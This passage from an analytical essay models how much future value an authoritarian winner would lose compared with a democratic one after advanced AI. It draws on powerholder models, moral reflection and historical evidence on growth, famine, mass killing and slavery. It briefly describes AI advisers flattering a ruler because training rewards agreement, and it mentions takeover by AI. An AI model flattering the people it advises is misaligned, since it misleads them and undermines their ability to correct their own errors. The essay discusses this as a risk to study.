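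Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is roughly 10,000 to 1 million, based on these models and the benefits of powerholders correcting one another's values. Its best guess is that the true optimum is higher. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimacy of coups, and the likelihood that people who seize power have worse values than a random sample of humanity.

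Forethought also thinks the case for diversity probably gets stronger if the correct theory of value has diminishing returns, because a minority could then achieve most of the possible value with a small share of the galaxies. However, the model gives a world of easygoers a score of zero, and some theories with diminishing returns would not. If a pleasant, free Milky Way already achieves most of the possible value, an easygoing dictator could build one alone, and L would be small.

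### Goods that many people value a little

Dividing up the galaxies doesn't help much when rivals are common, because everyone wants the same ones. Two people with linear preferences can at most double what each gets, and only if a single use of a galaxy satisfies both almost completely. Forethought points out that two people who care about worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

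Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes how people could bargain to fund moral public goods, which are things many people want to exist for moral reasons but few would pay for alone, such as an end to extreme poverty. People who disagree about almost everything may each care slightly about the same good and can agree to fund it together.

In the essay's main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it for a private good, such as simulations of themselves, or for a shared good, such as civilisations of happy people. A person's utility is

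x + m × y

where x is the number of galaxies that produce their own private good, y is the number that produce the shared good, and m is how much they value the shared good relative to the private one. If everyone keeps their galaxy for themselves, each person has a utility of 1. If all N people produce the shared good, each has a utility of m × N. The joint plan is therefore worthwhile only if N is at least 1/m.

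If m is one thousandth, so that each person values the shared good a thousandth as much as their private good, a million people can each raise their utility from 1 to 1,000 by cooperating. A group of fewer than a thousand would gain nothing by cooperating. A committee of seven would cooperate only if its members valued the shared good at least a seventh as much as their private goods, and a lone ruler would have to value it at least as much as his private good.

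In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought guesses that m is equally likely to have any order of magnitude between one millionth and 1. On that guess, the probability that cooperation is worthwhile is 14% for seven people, 50% for a thousand and 100% for a million. If only the shared good has value and people make every worthwhile deal, L is 86% for a committee of seven.

That is almost the same as the 85% in the table above, but it does not independently support that figure. Both calculations spread belief evenly over five or six powers of ten, and going from one person to seven covers less than one power of ten.

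The 86% figure also depends on the shared good being worth having. Forethought acknowledges that people might cooperate to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be bad, or to keep vast regions of space as nature reserves, which it treats as worthless. Private consumption would be better in both cases, so a million cooperating people could do worse than a selfish dictator. Forethought doesn't expect this to be typical, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. A more likely problem is that humans would fund societies of happy humans when other kinds of minds could flourish more with the same resources.

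### Why the model needs taxes

In the example with a million people, someone who keeps their galaxy while everyone else contributes gets a utility of about 1,001, compared with 1,000 if they contribute too. Everyone therefore has a reason to keep their galaxy, but if they all do, each gets a utility of 1.

Forethought initially hoped that superintelligent AI would solve this problem by helping people write reliable contracts. One option is an assurance contract, in which people pay only if enough others sign. A contract that requires everyone's signature fails if one person refuses, but if it requires only 90%, each person can hope that the others will reach the threshold without them.

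The essay calculates how often a 90% contract would succeed if everyone chose their best strategy. With 100 million people who each value the shared good at 0.1% of their private good, it succeeds 99% of the time. If they value the shared good at only 0.001%, the contract succeeds 0.001% of the time, even though each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900 to them. People might even change their values in advance to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it.

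Governments avoid these problems by making people pay. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for, and opposes splitting the future into millions of independent societies that no one can compel to contribute.

The combination matters because spreading power without taxes can do harm. In one case from the essay's appendix, both kinds of good have diminishing returns. Suppose each person's utility is √x + k√g, where x is their private spending and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. The ratio of shared to private spending is then k² under a dictator, k²/N among N people who can't cooperate, and k²N among N people who can. With k at 0.1 and N at 1,000, the dictator spends 1% of all resources on the shared good, people who can't cooperate spend 0.001%, and people who can spend 91%.

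Measured by that spending, an authoritarian victory loses 99% of the value that a democracy able to tax would achieve. But the dictator achieves about a thousand times as much as a free society that can't tax, because he has only one person's private wants to satisfy before spending on anything else.

### Preferences that make the number unimportant

Many people don't give more to charity when they learn that their money would do more good. Forethought notes that this is consistent with spending a fixed share of one's resources on moral goods, regardless of how much good those resources would do. Cooperation lets each person get more of a shared good for what they contribute, but such people would not contribute a larger share in response. If a dictator and each of a million citizens would spend the same share, L is zero.

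Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about a future with vastly more wealth, but it gives little reason to expect people to spend more generously just because they can afford to.

L can also change sign if people's private wants can be fully satisfied. Forethought considers people who each want only one unit of private goods. Suppose 50 such people share 1,000 units, and each values a unit of the shared good at a hundredth of a private unit. If they cooperate, each person gets 50 units of the shared good for every unit they contribute, but these are worth only half a private unit to them. They therefore satisfy their private wants first and leave 950 units for the shared good. A dictator with the same preferences leaves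 999, which makes L −5%. If the resources included whole galaxies, private wants of this kind would use a trivial fraction of them under either regime, and L would be close to zero.

Some people might not want to bargain. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Controlling half of all matter would give this person a quarter of the maximum value, but a 50% chance of controlling all of it would give them half the maximum in expectation, so they would prefer to fight. Adding more people like them would bring conflict instead of trade. Tomasik thinks such preferences are rare.

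### Cooperation with distant agents

Even a dictator with nobody to bargain with might have a reason to fund shared goods, based on an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe, or a collection of many universes, may contain enormous numbers of agents who make decisions in similar ways. One agent's choice can't affect the others, but it gives evidence about what they will choose. That evidence is a reason to act under evidential decision theory, but not under causal decision theory, where only an action's effects count.

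Suppose a dictator can create either copies of himself or civilisations of happy people. Whichever he chooses, similar rulers elsewhere are probably making the same choice. Their copies of themselves are worthless to him, but he values happy civilisations wherever they are. The benefit of choosing the civilisations therefore depends on how many correlated agents share his wider values compared with how many share his private ones. Forethought suggests that this ratio could exceed 10^30, far more than the million or so that he would need. He also has no incentive to free-ride, because keeping his resources for himself would be evidence that the others are doing the same.

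This could lower L a great deal. The committee of seven had a 14% chance of funding the shared good. If there is a 20% chance that evidential reasoning would persuade the committee when ordinary cooperation wouldn't, V_A rises from 14% to 31% of V_D, and L falls from 86% to 69%. If that chance is 50%, L falls to 43%. A democratic winner with a million powerholders gains nothing in this example, because it already funds the shared good through taxes.

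Even 20% may be too high, because the rulers would have to accept a disputed decision theory, believe that vast numbers of correlated agents exist, and care at least slightly about something those agents also value. Forethought's writers disagree about how large the multiplier would be. But a bargain that includes many kinds of minds might lead to better outcomes than one among humans alone, so a dictator who accepted this reasoning could do more good than an electorate that didn't.

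### Counting powerholders in real governments

The models don't give figures for how many people hold power in actual regimes, and official numbers could support very different estimates. China's highest party body, the Politburo Standing Committee, has had seven members since 2012. The party's Central Committee has about 200 full members, and the party has about 100 million members. The United States has 535 voting members of Congress and more than 200 million eligible voters.

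With bodhisattvas and rivals at 1 in 10,000, and leaving out destroyers, the first model gives these results:

| Authoritarian powerholders | Democratic powerholders | V_A | V_D | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Committee | Eligible voters | 0.07% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Central Committee | Congress | 2% | 5% | about 60% |
| All party members | Eligible voters | 50% | 50% | 0% |

These numbers are for two countries, and other states of the same types would have different numbers of powerholders. A personal dictatorship may have only one, while a military government may have dozens.

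Formal membership is also a poor guide to influence. An ordinary party member has no say over what happens to a galaxy, and a voter mostly chooses between candidates. The first model holds only if people with unusual values can acquire resources and use them freely, which elections don't guarantee. A bodhisattva who is one voter in 10,000 will lose every vote, and a majority could ban the projects they care about.

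If people do have that freedom, unequal wealth barely changes the first model's result. Suppose a ruler owns 99% of everything and a million subjects share the rest. The ruler is almost certainly an easygoer, so the subjects who want distant galaxies can buy them cheaply, and the expected value is still 50%. An authoritarian state could therefore score as well as a democracy if it let its subjects own and settle distant space. A ruler with no interest in those galaxies might still forbid this, because independent colonies could one day threaten the regime.

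Inequality matters much more for shared goods than for private ones. If a tax took everything everyone owned to fund a shared good, a person who values that good a thousandth as much as their private good would gain only if they owned less than a thousandth of all resources. Someone who owned a tenth would lose a hundred times more than they gained, and would try to block the tax. Tomasik argues that compromises generally reflect each side's chance of winning a fight, whatever people think about equal votes. Counting people without power therefore overstates N, the number of people who hold power.

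The effective number of powerholders is also smaller when they think alike. Forethought assumes that powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen living people, and admits that this is least realistic for small groups, whose members often have similar backgrounds. If 10,000 party officials were so alike that they amounted to 100 independent people, their score would fall from 43% to 1%, and L relative to a million powerholders would rise from 14% to 98%. Conformity matters less in a large electorate. If 200 million voters amounted to only 50,000 independent people, they would still score 50%.

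Even a large electorate may be too small to fund goods that people value very weakly. In an example from Forethought, each of 10 billion people values private goods 5 billion times as much as a shared good. If all 10 billion cooperate, they spend 99% of their wealth on the shared good. Any group of fewer than 5 billion spends nothing on it, so a country with 200 million voters that ruled the world alone would spend no more on it than a dictator would. Forethought considers ratios in the billions somewhat plausible, but ratios in the thousands or millions more plausible.

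National loyalty could also divert money from the universal good. The newsletter edition of Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a nationalist who values national benefit a hundredth as much as private goods, and the universal good a ten-thousandth as much. Cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists multiplies the value of this person's contribution by 10 million, while cooperating with all 10 billion people on the universal good multiplies it by only 1 million. Such nationalists would choose the national project even if everyone in the world could vote, and a democratic winner that let only its own citizens vote would make that choice easier.

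AI could also separate economic power from political power. If machines do nearly all the work, most income will go to the owners of capital, and Forethought notes that capital is distributed far more unequally than labour. Voters would keep a real say over shared goods if their elected government could still tax those owners. If it couldn't, and 3,000 shareholders controlled everything, that democracy would score 23% in the first model, compared with 50% for an authoritarian state that let a million people own and use distant galaxies.

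## Arguments about moral reflection under a dictator and in an open society

Small groups score badly in those models because of a guess that very few people would put distant galaxies to their best use. If nearly everyone would do so after enough thought, a lone ruler probably would too. L therefore depends on what values a ruler and everyone else would reach through moral reflection, which means revising their values through argument, experience and advice.

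### Why any ruler might get there

The optimistic argument begins with the premise that humans are poorly equipped for moral philosophy. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, only just able to do it. A ruler with superintelligent advice would overcome that limit. Many moral disputes are really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. Others come from errors in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. AI could clear up both. It could also run billions of simulations for one person, each exploring what that person would conclude after millions of years of thought.

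The ruler would be rich as well. Most people need fewer resources to satisfy their selfish wants than their altruistic ones, so someone who cares only a little about others might still spend most of his galaxies on them. He would also be safe from the rivals and rebels that past rulers had reason to fear. If all this is right, an ordinary autocrat could pursue much the same future as a thoughtful electorate, and L would be close to zero.

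The argument depends on what Forethought calls "WAM-convergence", short for widespread, accurate and motivational. Most people with power must arrive at the correct view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. They must also be willing to change their goals if they learn that something else is better. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she thinks that is the best thing to do. Reflection can redirect her if she would switch to something else on learning that it was better, but not if she would carry on regardless.

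Even if most people would converge on the right view and act on it, a lone ruler might not. If 60% of people would, a randomly chosen ruler has a 40% chance of failing to do so, while an open society in which such people hold 60% of the power could achieve most of the possible value by bargaining. L would then be up to 40%. It approaches zero only if almost everyone would converge, or if the open society fails to use this advantage.

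### Thinking longer could drive people apart

Forethought doubts that even most people would converge on the same values. People today agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy largely because these help with almost any goal. Once AI can supply them in full, people will turn to what they want for its own sake, and they differ on what that is. For example, a life designed for maximum pleasure might become a uniform state of bliss with hardly any preferences. Someone who thinks a good life consists of fulfilled preferences would see little value in it.

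Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after 10 metres, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. Humanity has done very little reflecting so far, so people's agreement today is weak evidence about whether they would agree after much more. Advanced technology makes views diverge further, because people could alter their own minds or take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities.

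People reflecting on morality would need some reason to converge. Moral realists believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, and such facts might provide that reason. Forethought accepts that convergence is more likely if realism is true, but expects the correct view to seem alien to most people. People may avoid learning what morality demands of them if moral beliefs motivate by themselves, or learn it without changing how they act if such beliefs don't.

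If there are no such facts, each person's standard might be what they would want after reflecting in the way they prefer. This reflection involves too many choices for everyone to make them the same way. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best, and on what sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. People also differ in how they reflect. One person might give up a strong intuition for a simpler theory, while another might refuse to move far from their present values.

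This second possibility changes what L means, because "accurate" now means close to what the person making the estimate would want on reflection. A liberal and a loyal member of an authoritarian ruling party could therefore give opposite answers without either making a mistake.

If people's moral views don't converge on reflection, both V_D and V_A are lower. A population with widely differing views is no more likely to agree on the right answer than a dictator is to find it. The open society's advantage comes from the bargaining described in the powerholder models. Without that bargaining, the case against convergence gives little reason to prefer either winner.

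### Whether a ruler would act on the answer

A ruler might not ask what is good even if he could find out. Forethought notes that politicians today pick advisers who share their outlook, and want advice on how to act on it, not on whether it is wrong. A ruler could likewise order AI to reason only from his religion, his party's doctrine or his nation's interests.

A dictator might also hear what moral reflection would conclude and ignore it. Forethought asks us to imagine buying a birthday present for a partner while suspecting that, after countless years of ethical thought, we would spend the money on someone else. Most of us would still buy the present. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought also might not persuade them today. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

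Wealth may help less than the optimist hopes, because some selfish desires have no limit. A ruler might always want more galaxies to own as collector's items, or more shrines to his image.

Voters have these faults too. Forethought adds that people may vote to show loyalty to a social group, without weighing the reasons for a policy. But a large electorate is far more likely to include someone who would accept the conclusion of a moral argument, whatever it was, than a lone ruler is to be such a person.

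### Critics who do not depend on the ruler

Part of the case for open societies is that they give people more reason to reflect on their moral views. MacAskill has argued that moral progress comes partly from people having to defend their views in public, and that this pressure disappears when power is highly concentrated. In an open society, someone who thinks a common practice is wrong can publish the argument, recruit allies and organise until others find the issue hard to ignore, all without permission from the people who benefit from the practice. Rival movements also have a reason to look for each other's mistakes. Forethought thinks that moral diversity among powerholders plausibly improves reflection, though it also makes conflict more likely.

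A dictator mostly hears from people who depend on him. In 1959 the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple its meat deliveries within a year. He met the target by slaughtering dairy and breeding animals and buying livestock from other regions, and received one of the country's highest honours. Production collapsed the next year. His superiors had wanted good news, and the people who knew better had reason to keep quiet.

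AI advisers could flatter a ruler too. Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A ruler who controlled the training could select for advisers that tell him he is right, without quite intending to.

An optimist can reply that a superintelligence good enough to run an economy must be able to tell truth from wishful thinking, and that a ruler could order it to be honest. This is a good reply about meat production, where a false report eventually leads to empty shops, but a weaker one about values. If an AI adviser wrongly assures a ruler that his moral instincts are sound, no later event will expose the error, and he can't easily distinguish honest agreement from flattery. Citizens of a democracy would also have flattering AI advisers, but if those advisers reinforce the different views that citizens already hold, people will still have opponents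 to argue with.

Open debate can also overlook groups that can't speak for themselves. Forethought points out that many past reforms came about because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes. Chickens can't do that, and neither can people who will never exist unless someone decides to create them. Developers could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, though that servitude might still be wrong. Other people would need to campaign for these groups, which an open society at least allows.

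OscarD's forecast of a wasteful Chinese-led future relies on his view that growing concern for women, ethnic minorities, animals and future people began mostly in the West and spread from there. That pattern could reflect Western culture more than democratic government. In response, he points to Taiwan, which shares much of mainland China's heritage but has democratic institutions, and which he thinks does much better on pluralism and moral innovation. One comparison can't settle the matter, but comparing societies with similar heritage and different governments is the right approach to a question about regimes.

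### Could a secure ruler recreate those conditions?

OscarD suggested that a regime nobody could overthrow might police speech less. In OscarD's example, tiny drones disable anyone who attempts serious violence, so the police no longer need to hunt for dissent in advance. But rulers also censor for reasons other than fear. Some believe their own doctrine and want others to believe it, and some want admiration. AI would also make surveillance cheaper, so a secure ruler might keep up repression that he no longer needs.

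Even a real loosening of censorship might not reduce L much. If the regime tolerates criticism because criticism can't change anything, its subjects may live better while the ruler uses distant galaxies as he would have anyway. And if a ruler fixes the goals of his AI systems in the first decade and relaxes censorship in the fifth, the criticism comes too late to change those goals.

A dictator could instead order AI systems to argue for every value system, including some that no living person holds. These advocates might be more numerous and more able than any that a free society has produced. This is probably the best reply to the argument from dissent, because it supplies a variety of views without free citizens. But the advocates couldn't put pressure on the dictator, who chooses the judge and can end the debate when it becomes unpleasant. A protest movement, by contrast, can continue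 after the government has stopped listening.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that change their values in response to moral argument, once those systems are aligned and well tested. If an authoritarian and a democratic winner did this equally well, L could be small, because the winner's own values would then have little influence. But a dictator whose power rests on obedient AI would have to give up that power. Elected governments might also resist, though they have some practice in handing power to people they disagree with.

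Wei Dai, who dissented from OscarD's verdict, questions whether moral reflection would go well in an open society. He thinks that, whoever wins, AI-optimised persuasion would probably replace debate between people and break a process of moral progress that nobody understands well. He worries that competition would make this worse by derailing philosophical progress. For instance, a group that paused to examine its values might lose followers to groups that spent the time on persuasion. A single ruler would have no such rivals, and one wise enough to worry about his own errors could build new institutions for reflection. Wei Dai accepts that spreading power out seems to have been better for moral progress in the past.

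His worry is a stronger reason to lower V_D than to raise V_A. Competition could damage debate even among well-meaning people, while having no rivals helps only if the ruler wants to find out when he is wrong.

Forethought lists other obstacles that could ruin the future even if people would converge under good conditions, and they aren't all worse under the same regime. One is that nobody controls what happens and evolutionary pressures determine it, which is more likely among many competitors than under one ruler. Another is early lock-in, which is a greater danger with a ruler who can impose it alone. A third is a false idea so catchy that anyone who considers it is likely to adopt it and never give it up. Open discussion would spread such an idea faster, but under a dictatorship only one person would have to adopt it.

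### What kind of person the ruler might be

The discussion so far has concerned a more or less ordinary ruler. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, asks what someone who used AI to seize the world would be like. In this rough research note, he leans towards thinking that such a person would be worse than an AI that took over. L leaves out AI takeover, so only his account of the human is relevant to it.

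People who seize power may be morally worse than average, and Davidson expects them to be more narcissistic, manipulative and callous (the "dark triad" traits). He also thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to do evil out of sadism or revenge. Such evil on a cosmic scale could push V_A below zero. A human might also make terrible mistakes in handling threats and binding commitments. Davidson considers this risk very important, though a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid such mistakes.

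Davidson's main reason for hope is that callous people often behave badly because they gain from it. A world leader with amazing technology and abundant resources has less to gain from mistreating others, so he might behave better once his power is secure. In the forum discussion of the note, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one participant points out that conquerors have also had practical reasons to be kind. Hitler protected his inner circle, probably because he needed their cooperation. A ruler who could replace everyone with machines would not need anyone's cooperation. Security therefore removes practical reasons for kindness as well as cruelty, so the ruler's behavior would depend on what he wants for its own sake.

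The participants disagree about what a dictator would want beyond physical needs. One thinks that most other human desires are about people, even if the desire is to make them cower, so a human ruler would at least want people to exist. Another thinks that an uncaring dictator might prefer AI companions, which could be funnier, kinder and more interesting than humans. This participant also doubts that people ever satisfy their "basic needs" and turn to higher things, because the standard keeps rising. Two centuries ago, for example, nobody would have called air conditioning a necessity.

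Another participant argues that most of the universe could turn out well even if the places the ruler sees might be bad, because power-hungry people rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies. This works only if the ruler lets others settle the rest. A critic replies that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would have a purely selfish reason to want every galaxy, because he would send self-replicating probes to turn all reachable matter into stored energy.

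One participant in the discussion considers human takeover much more recoverable than AI takeover, because a human ruler can die and other people can change his mind. An objection is that the ruler would ask his AI how to cement his power, and the participant accepts that the answer might include immortality. Recovery is therefore most likely if the ruler has not yet used AI to protect himself from death and persuasion.

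Davidson's description doesn't apply directly to every authoritarian winner. A party official who rose over decades and still answers to colleagues differs from someone who seized control of the world in a coup. An American president or company head could also use AI to take over, so the note's concerns apply to V_D too.

### Assumptions that make the loss small or large

L is small if almost everyone would converge on the right moral view and the ruler accepts open-ended reflection, gets honest advice and puts off the big decisions until he has finished reflecting. It is also small if the democratic winner wastes the future too, because competition or threats ruin both debate and bargaining. L is large if people would reach very different moral views but an open society lets the few who get it right bargain for resources, or if people would converge but the ruler refuses to listen. The values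 below are illustrative.

| Case | V_D | V_A | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| People converge and the ruler listens | 0.80 | 0.70 | 13% |
| People converge but the ruler refuses to listen | 0.80 | 0.10 | 88% |
| People scatter and an open society can bargain | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% |
| People scatter and bargaining fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0% |

Someone persuaded by Forethought might give each of the last two cases a probability of 45%, leaving 10% for convergence. V_D is then about 0.13, and over 60% of it comes from the 10% chance of convergence. L is 39% if an authoritarian ruler would certainly act on a moral argument that went against him in the convergence case, and 85% if he certainly wouldn't. So even someone who thinks convergence is unlikely has to judge whether the ruler would act on such an argument.

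## The historical record of democracies and autocracies

Researchers have compared the results of hundreds of dictators with those of elected governments, though none of these dictators had superintelligent advice. Income is the outcome economists have measured most carefully. How far each kind of regime extends moral concern affects L more directly but is much harder to measure.

### Income

Democracies are richer than autocracies on average, but wealth may help to produce democracy, and features such as geography may affect both. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate the effect of democracy by studying countries that changed regime. Their data cover 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. Countries often democratise after a slump, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of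 democracy with those of the slump and the recovery. After adjusting for each country's recent income, Acemoglu and colleagues found that democratisation raised income per person by about 20% within 25 years. When they instead used regional waves of democratisation to predict each country's regime, the estimate was about 25%. Six estimates of the long-run effect in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) range from 16% to 26%.

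These figures depend heavily on how fast the benefit fades. In Acemoglu and colleagues' main model, democracy adds about 0.79% to income each year, while 3.7% of the accumulated gain fades each year. The gain stops growing when the two amounts are equal, at about 21% (0.79 / 0.037). The model assumes that all countries share the same underlying growth trend and adjust at the same speed. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026) relaxes these assumptions using the same data, but leaves out countries with short records.

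| What can differ between countries | Yearly gain from democracy | Share of gain lost each year | Long-run effect on income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trend nor speed | 0.79% | 3.7% | 21% |
| Trend | 0.95% | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| Trend and speed | 1.29% | 21.8% | 5.9% |
| Trend, speed and effect of democracy | 1.50% | 34.8% | 4.3% |

The yearly gain is larger in the lower rows, but it fades so fast that the long-run effect drops to 4% to 6%. None of those three estimates is clearly different from zero. The last row covers only the 73 countries whose regime changed.

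Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, also let the effect vary between countries and found an average of 10%. He showed that dropping as little as 3% to 7% of the observations makes the result from regional waves statistically insignificant. His own estimate remained significant until he dropped at least a third of them.

In *The Curse of Democracy*, by contrast, Narita and Sudo (2021) found that one standard deviation more democracy reduced growth by about 2 percentage points a year between 2001 and 2019. They put the difference between China and the United States at three standard deviations, which implies a growth gap of about 6 points a year. That is more than the average country's growth rate of 3.9%, and it is hard to believe that regime type alone has such a large effect. To separate cause from effect, they used historical predictors of democracy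 such as death rates among European settlers. But diseases that killed settlers could still slow an economy today. Narita and Sudo accept that none of their five predictors is ideal, but argue that the likely errors don't all run in the same direction.

Democracy probably raises income a little, but the evidence is compatible with no effect. That evidence is also about the average electoral democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that if North Korea became democratic by their definition, it would move closer to countries like Bangladesh and Nepal, and would not turn into South Korea.

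### Good and bad rulers

The average could hide large differences between autocrats. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, an unusual change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They compared growth in the five years before and after each death, and estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by 2.1 percentage points a year in autocracies. The effect was strongest where there was no legislature or political party to restrain the ruler. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death.

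They found no detectable effect in democracies, but only 22 of the deaths were of democratic leaders, so they could have missed one. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, later estimated the contributions of 650 leaders to growth and also found that leader quality varies more in autocracies. However, only about 45 leaders had an effect they could distinguish from chance. Autocrats were not overrepresented among them, because growth in autocracies is so erratic that it is difficult, even with hindsight, to tell whether a leader was good or lucky.

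V_A is an average over the rulers who might win, so a wide spread of results doesn't by itself make L large. Jones and Olken found that average growth was about the same after a leader's death as before it. If a few excellent futures contain most of the expected value, greater variation among rulers could even raise V_A. But a bad ruler's death has given past autocracies a chance to change course, and a locked-in autocracy might not have that chance. Deng Xiaoping could reverse Mao's economic policies because Mao had died.

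### Famine and mass killing

The economist Amartya Sen argued that elections and a free press protect people from famine, because a government that lets voters starve can expect public criticism and electoral defeat. *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), a blog post, quotes his claim that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, rich or poor. The post objects that Kenya had avoided famine since independence without being a democracy. Kenya's record shows that other governments can prevent famine too, but it doesn't contradict Sen, who claimed only that democracy is sufficient to prevent it.

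Bihar in India in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 are more serious counterexamples to Sen's claim, since critics classify all three as famines under elected governments. A defender of Sen could reply that some of those governments were not functioning democracies, but the more cases are excluded this way, the less the claim predicts. Even so, all three famines killed far fewer people than the one that followed China's Great Leap Forward, which killed between 15 million and 45 million on most estimates. Local officials in China had reported harvests that didn't exist, and no newspaper was free to contradict them.

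A country can prevent famine and still lose many people to everyday poverty. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that nearly 4 million fewer people would have died in India each year if it had had China's lower ordinary death rate. At that rate, everyday poverty killed as many people in India every eight years as China's great famine had. A free press reports a famine as an emergency but may treat chronic malnutrition as normal.

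Protection also depends on who can vote. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps 2 to 3 million subjects of the British Empire, who had no vote in British elections. If one democracy dominated the world, most people could be in the same position.

Democracies and autocracies differ most in mass killing. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, and attributed only about 2 million of these deaths to democracies. He chose figures between other people's high and low estimates, so exaggerated sources could inflate his totals. His count of 62 million for the Soviet Union is especially doubtful. Soviet archives record about 800,000 executions and more than 1.5 million deaths in labour camps under Stalin. Deportations and famine killed millions more, but most historians' totals are far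 below Rummel's. His worldwide total also depends on which deaths count as murder. He first excluded the deaths from China's famine, then added 38 million in 2005 after concluding that Mao had knowingly let it continue.

These disputes don't remove the contrast. Even if the Soviet figure were 10 million, non-democratic governments would still account for about 115 million deaths, against 2 million for democracies. However, more people lived under non-democracies for much of the century. Rummel also assigned each death to the government that did the killing, so his count for democracies excludes the 500,000 or more people the Indonesian army killed with American support in 1965 and 1966.

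The Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany account for about 70% of Rummel's total, and most autocracies killed far fewer people. The record therefore suggests that an authoritarian winner is more likely than a democratic one to be catastrophic, but it is weaker evidence that a typical authoritarian winner would be. This matters for L because, as the earlier examples showed, a small chance of a very bad future can outweigh everything else in V_A.

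### Slavery and serfdom

By the 1850s almost every white man in the United States could vote, but the country held nearly 4 million people in slavery in 1860. The Constitution gave slave states extra seats in the House of Representatives by counting three fifths of the people they enslaved. From 1836 to 1844 the House refused to discuss petitions against slavery. Abolition came only through a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

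In 1861, four years before American abolition, Tsar Alexander II freed about 23 million privately owned serfs by decree. Russia had lost the Crimean War, and he had warned his nobles that it was better to end serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below. The terms were harsh, since peasants had to pay for their land for decades. Still, an autocrat had overruled the people who profited from serfdom, while American slaveholders used their votes and seats in Congress to protect slavery.

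Freedom to argue and organise seems to have contributed more to the British abolition of slavery than a wide franchise did. When Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833, fewer than one in five British men could vote. But campaigners could publish, hold meetings and petition Parliament, and more than a million people signed petitions that year. Enslaved people in Jamaica had also staged a huge revolt shortly before the vote.

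Reforms by decree can be easy to undo. France's revolutionary assembly abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and a new republic abolished it again in 1848. Democracies can also reverse reforms. Starting in 1890, states in the American South took the vote away from most of the black men who had gained it after the Civil War, and many of their descendants did not regain it until the 1960s.

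### Women and animals

Autocrats have sometimes given women rights before democracies did. Soviet Russia legalised abortion in 1920, and China's Marriage Law of 1950 banned arranged marriage and concubinage. Swiss men denied women the national vote until 1971. But Stalin banned abortion again in 1936, and from 1980 the Chinese government enforced its one-child policy partly through forced abortions and sterilisations. Both governments treated women's rights as a tool of economic or population policy, and women had no independent organisations to help them resist when the policy changed. Where women won the vote through long campaigns, as in New Zealand in 1893, they usually kept it.

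Democracy's advantage is less clear in the treatment of animals. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, before most men could vote, and Nazi Germany adopted a strict animal protection law in 1933. Campaigners in democracies have since won reforms such as the European Union's ban on bare battery cages, which took effect in 2012. But factory farming also developed in democracies. Forethought notes that it did not exist in 1900 and that by 2025 factory farms were killing over 70 billion land animals a year.

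Animals are the group considered here most like the uncomplaining digital minds described earlier. If most of the future's value depends on how people treat such minds, the history of women's suffrage and abolition probably overstates the advantage of democracies.

### Mainland China and Taiwan

All these comparisons also reflect differences in culture, religion and wealth. Taiwan, OscarD's example, helps control for some of these differences. It was a dictatorship under martial law until 1987 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996. It passed a general animal protection law in 1998, while the mainland government did not adopt one that scholars there drafted in 2009. In 2019, Taiwan became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. Women hold over 40% of the seats in its legislature, compared with about a quarter in the mainland's National People's Congress, and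 no woman has ever sat on the Politburo Standing Committee.

Taiwan's history also shows that culture alone can't explain the reforms that followed martial law. Its people had much the same heritage under martial law as they do now, yet the government then imprisoned or executed thousands of political opponents.

However, Taiwan and the mainland differ in many other ways. Taiwan is more than twice as rich per person and has about 23 million people to the mainland's 1.4 billion. Japan ruled it from 1895 to 1945, and it never experienced the Cultural Revolution. Its security depends on the United States, which gives it a strong reason to present itself as more liberal than Beijing. Wealth is probably not the whole explanation. Singapore is richer than Taiwan and also has a mostly ethnic Chinese population, but the same party has ruled it since 1959, and it decriminalised sex between men only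 in 2022. It changed its constitution at the same time to protect the existing definition of marriage from court challenges.

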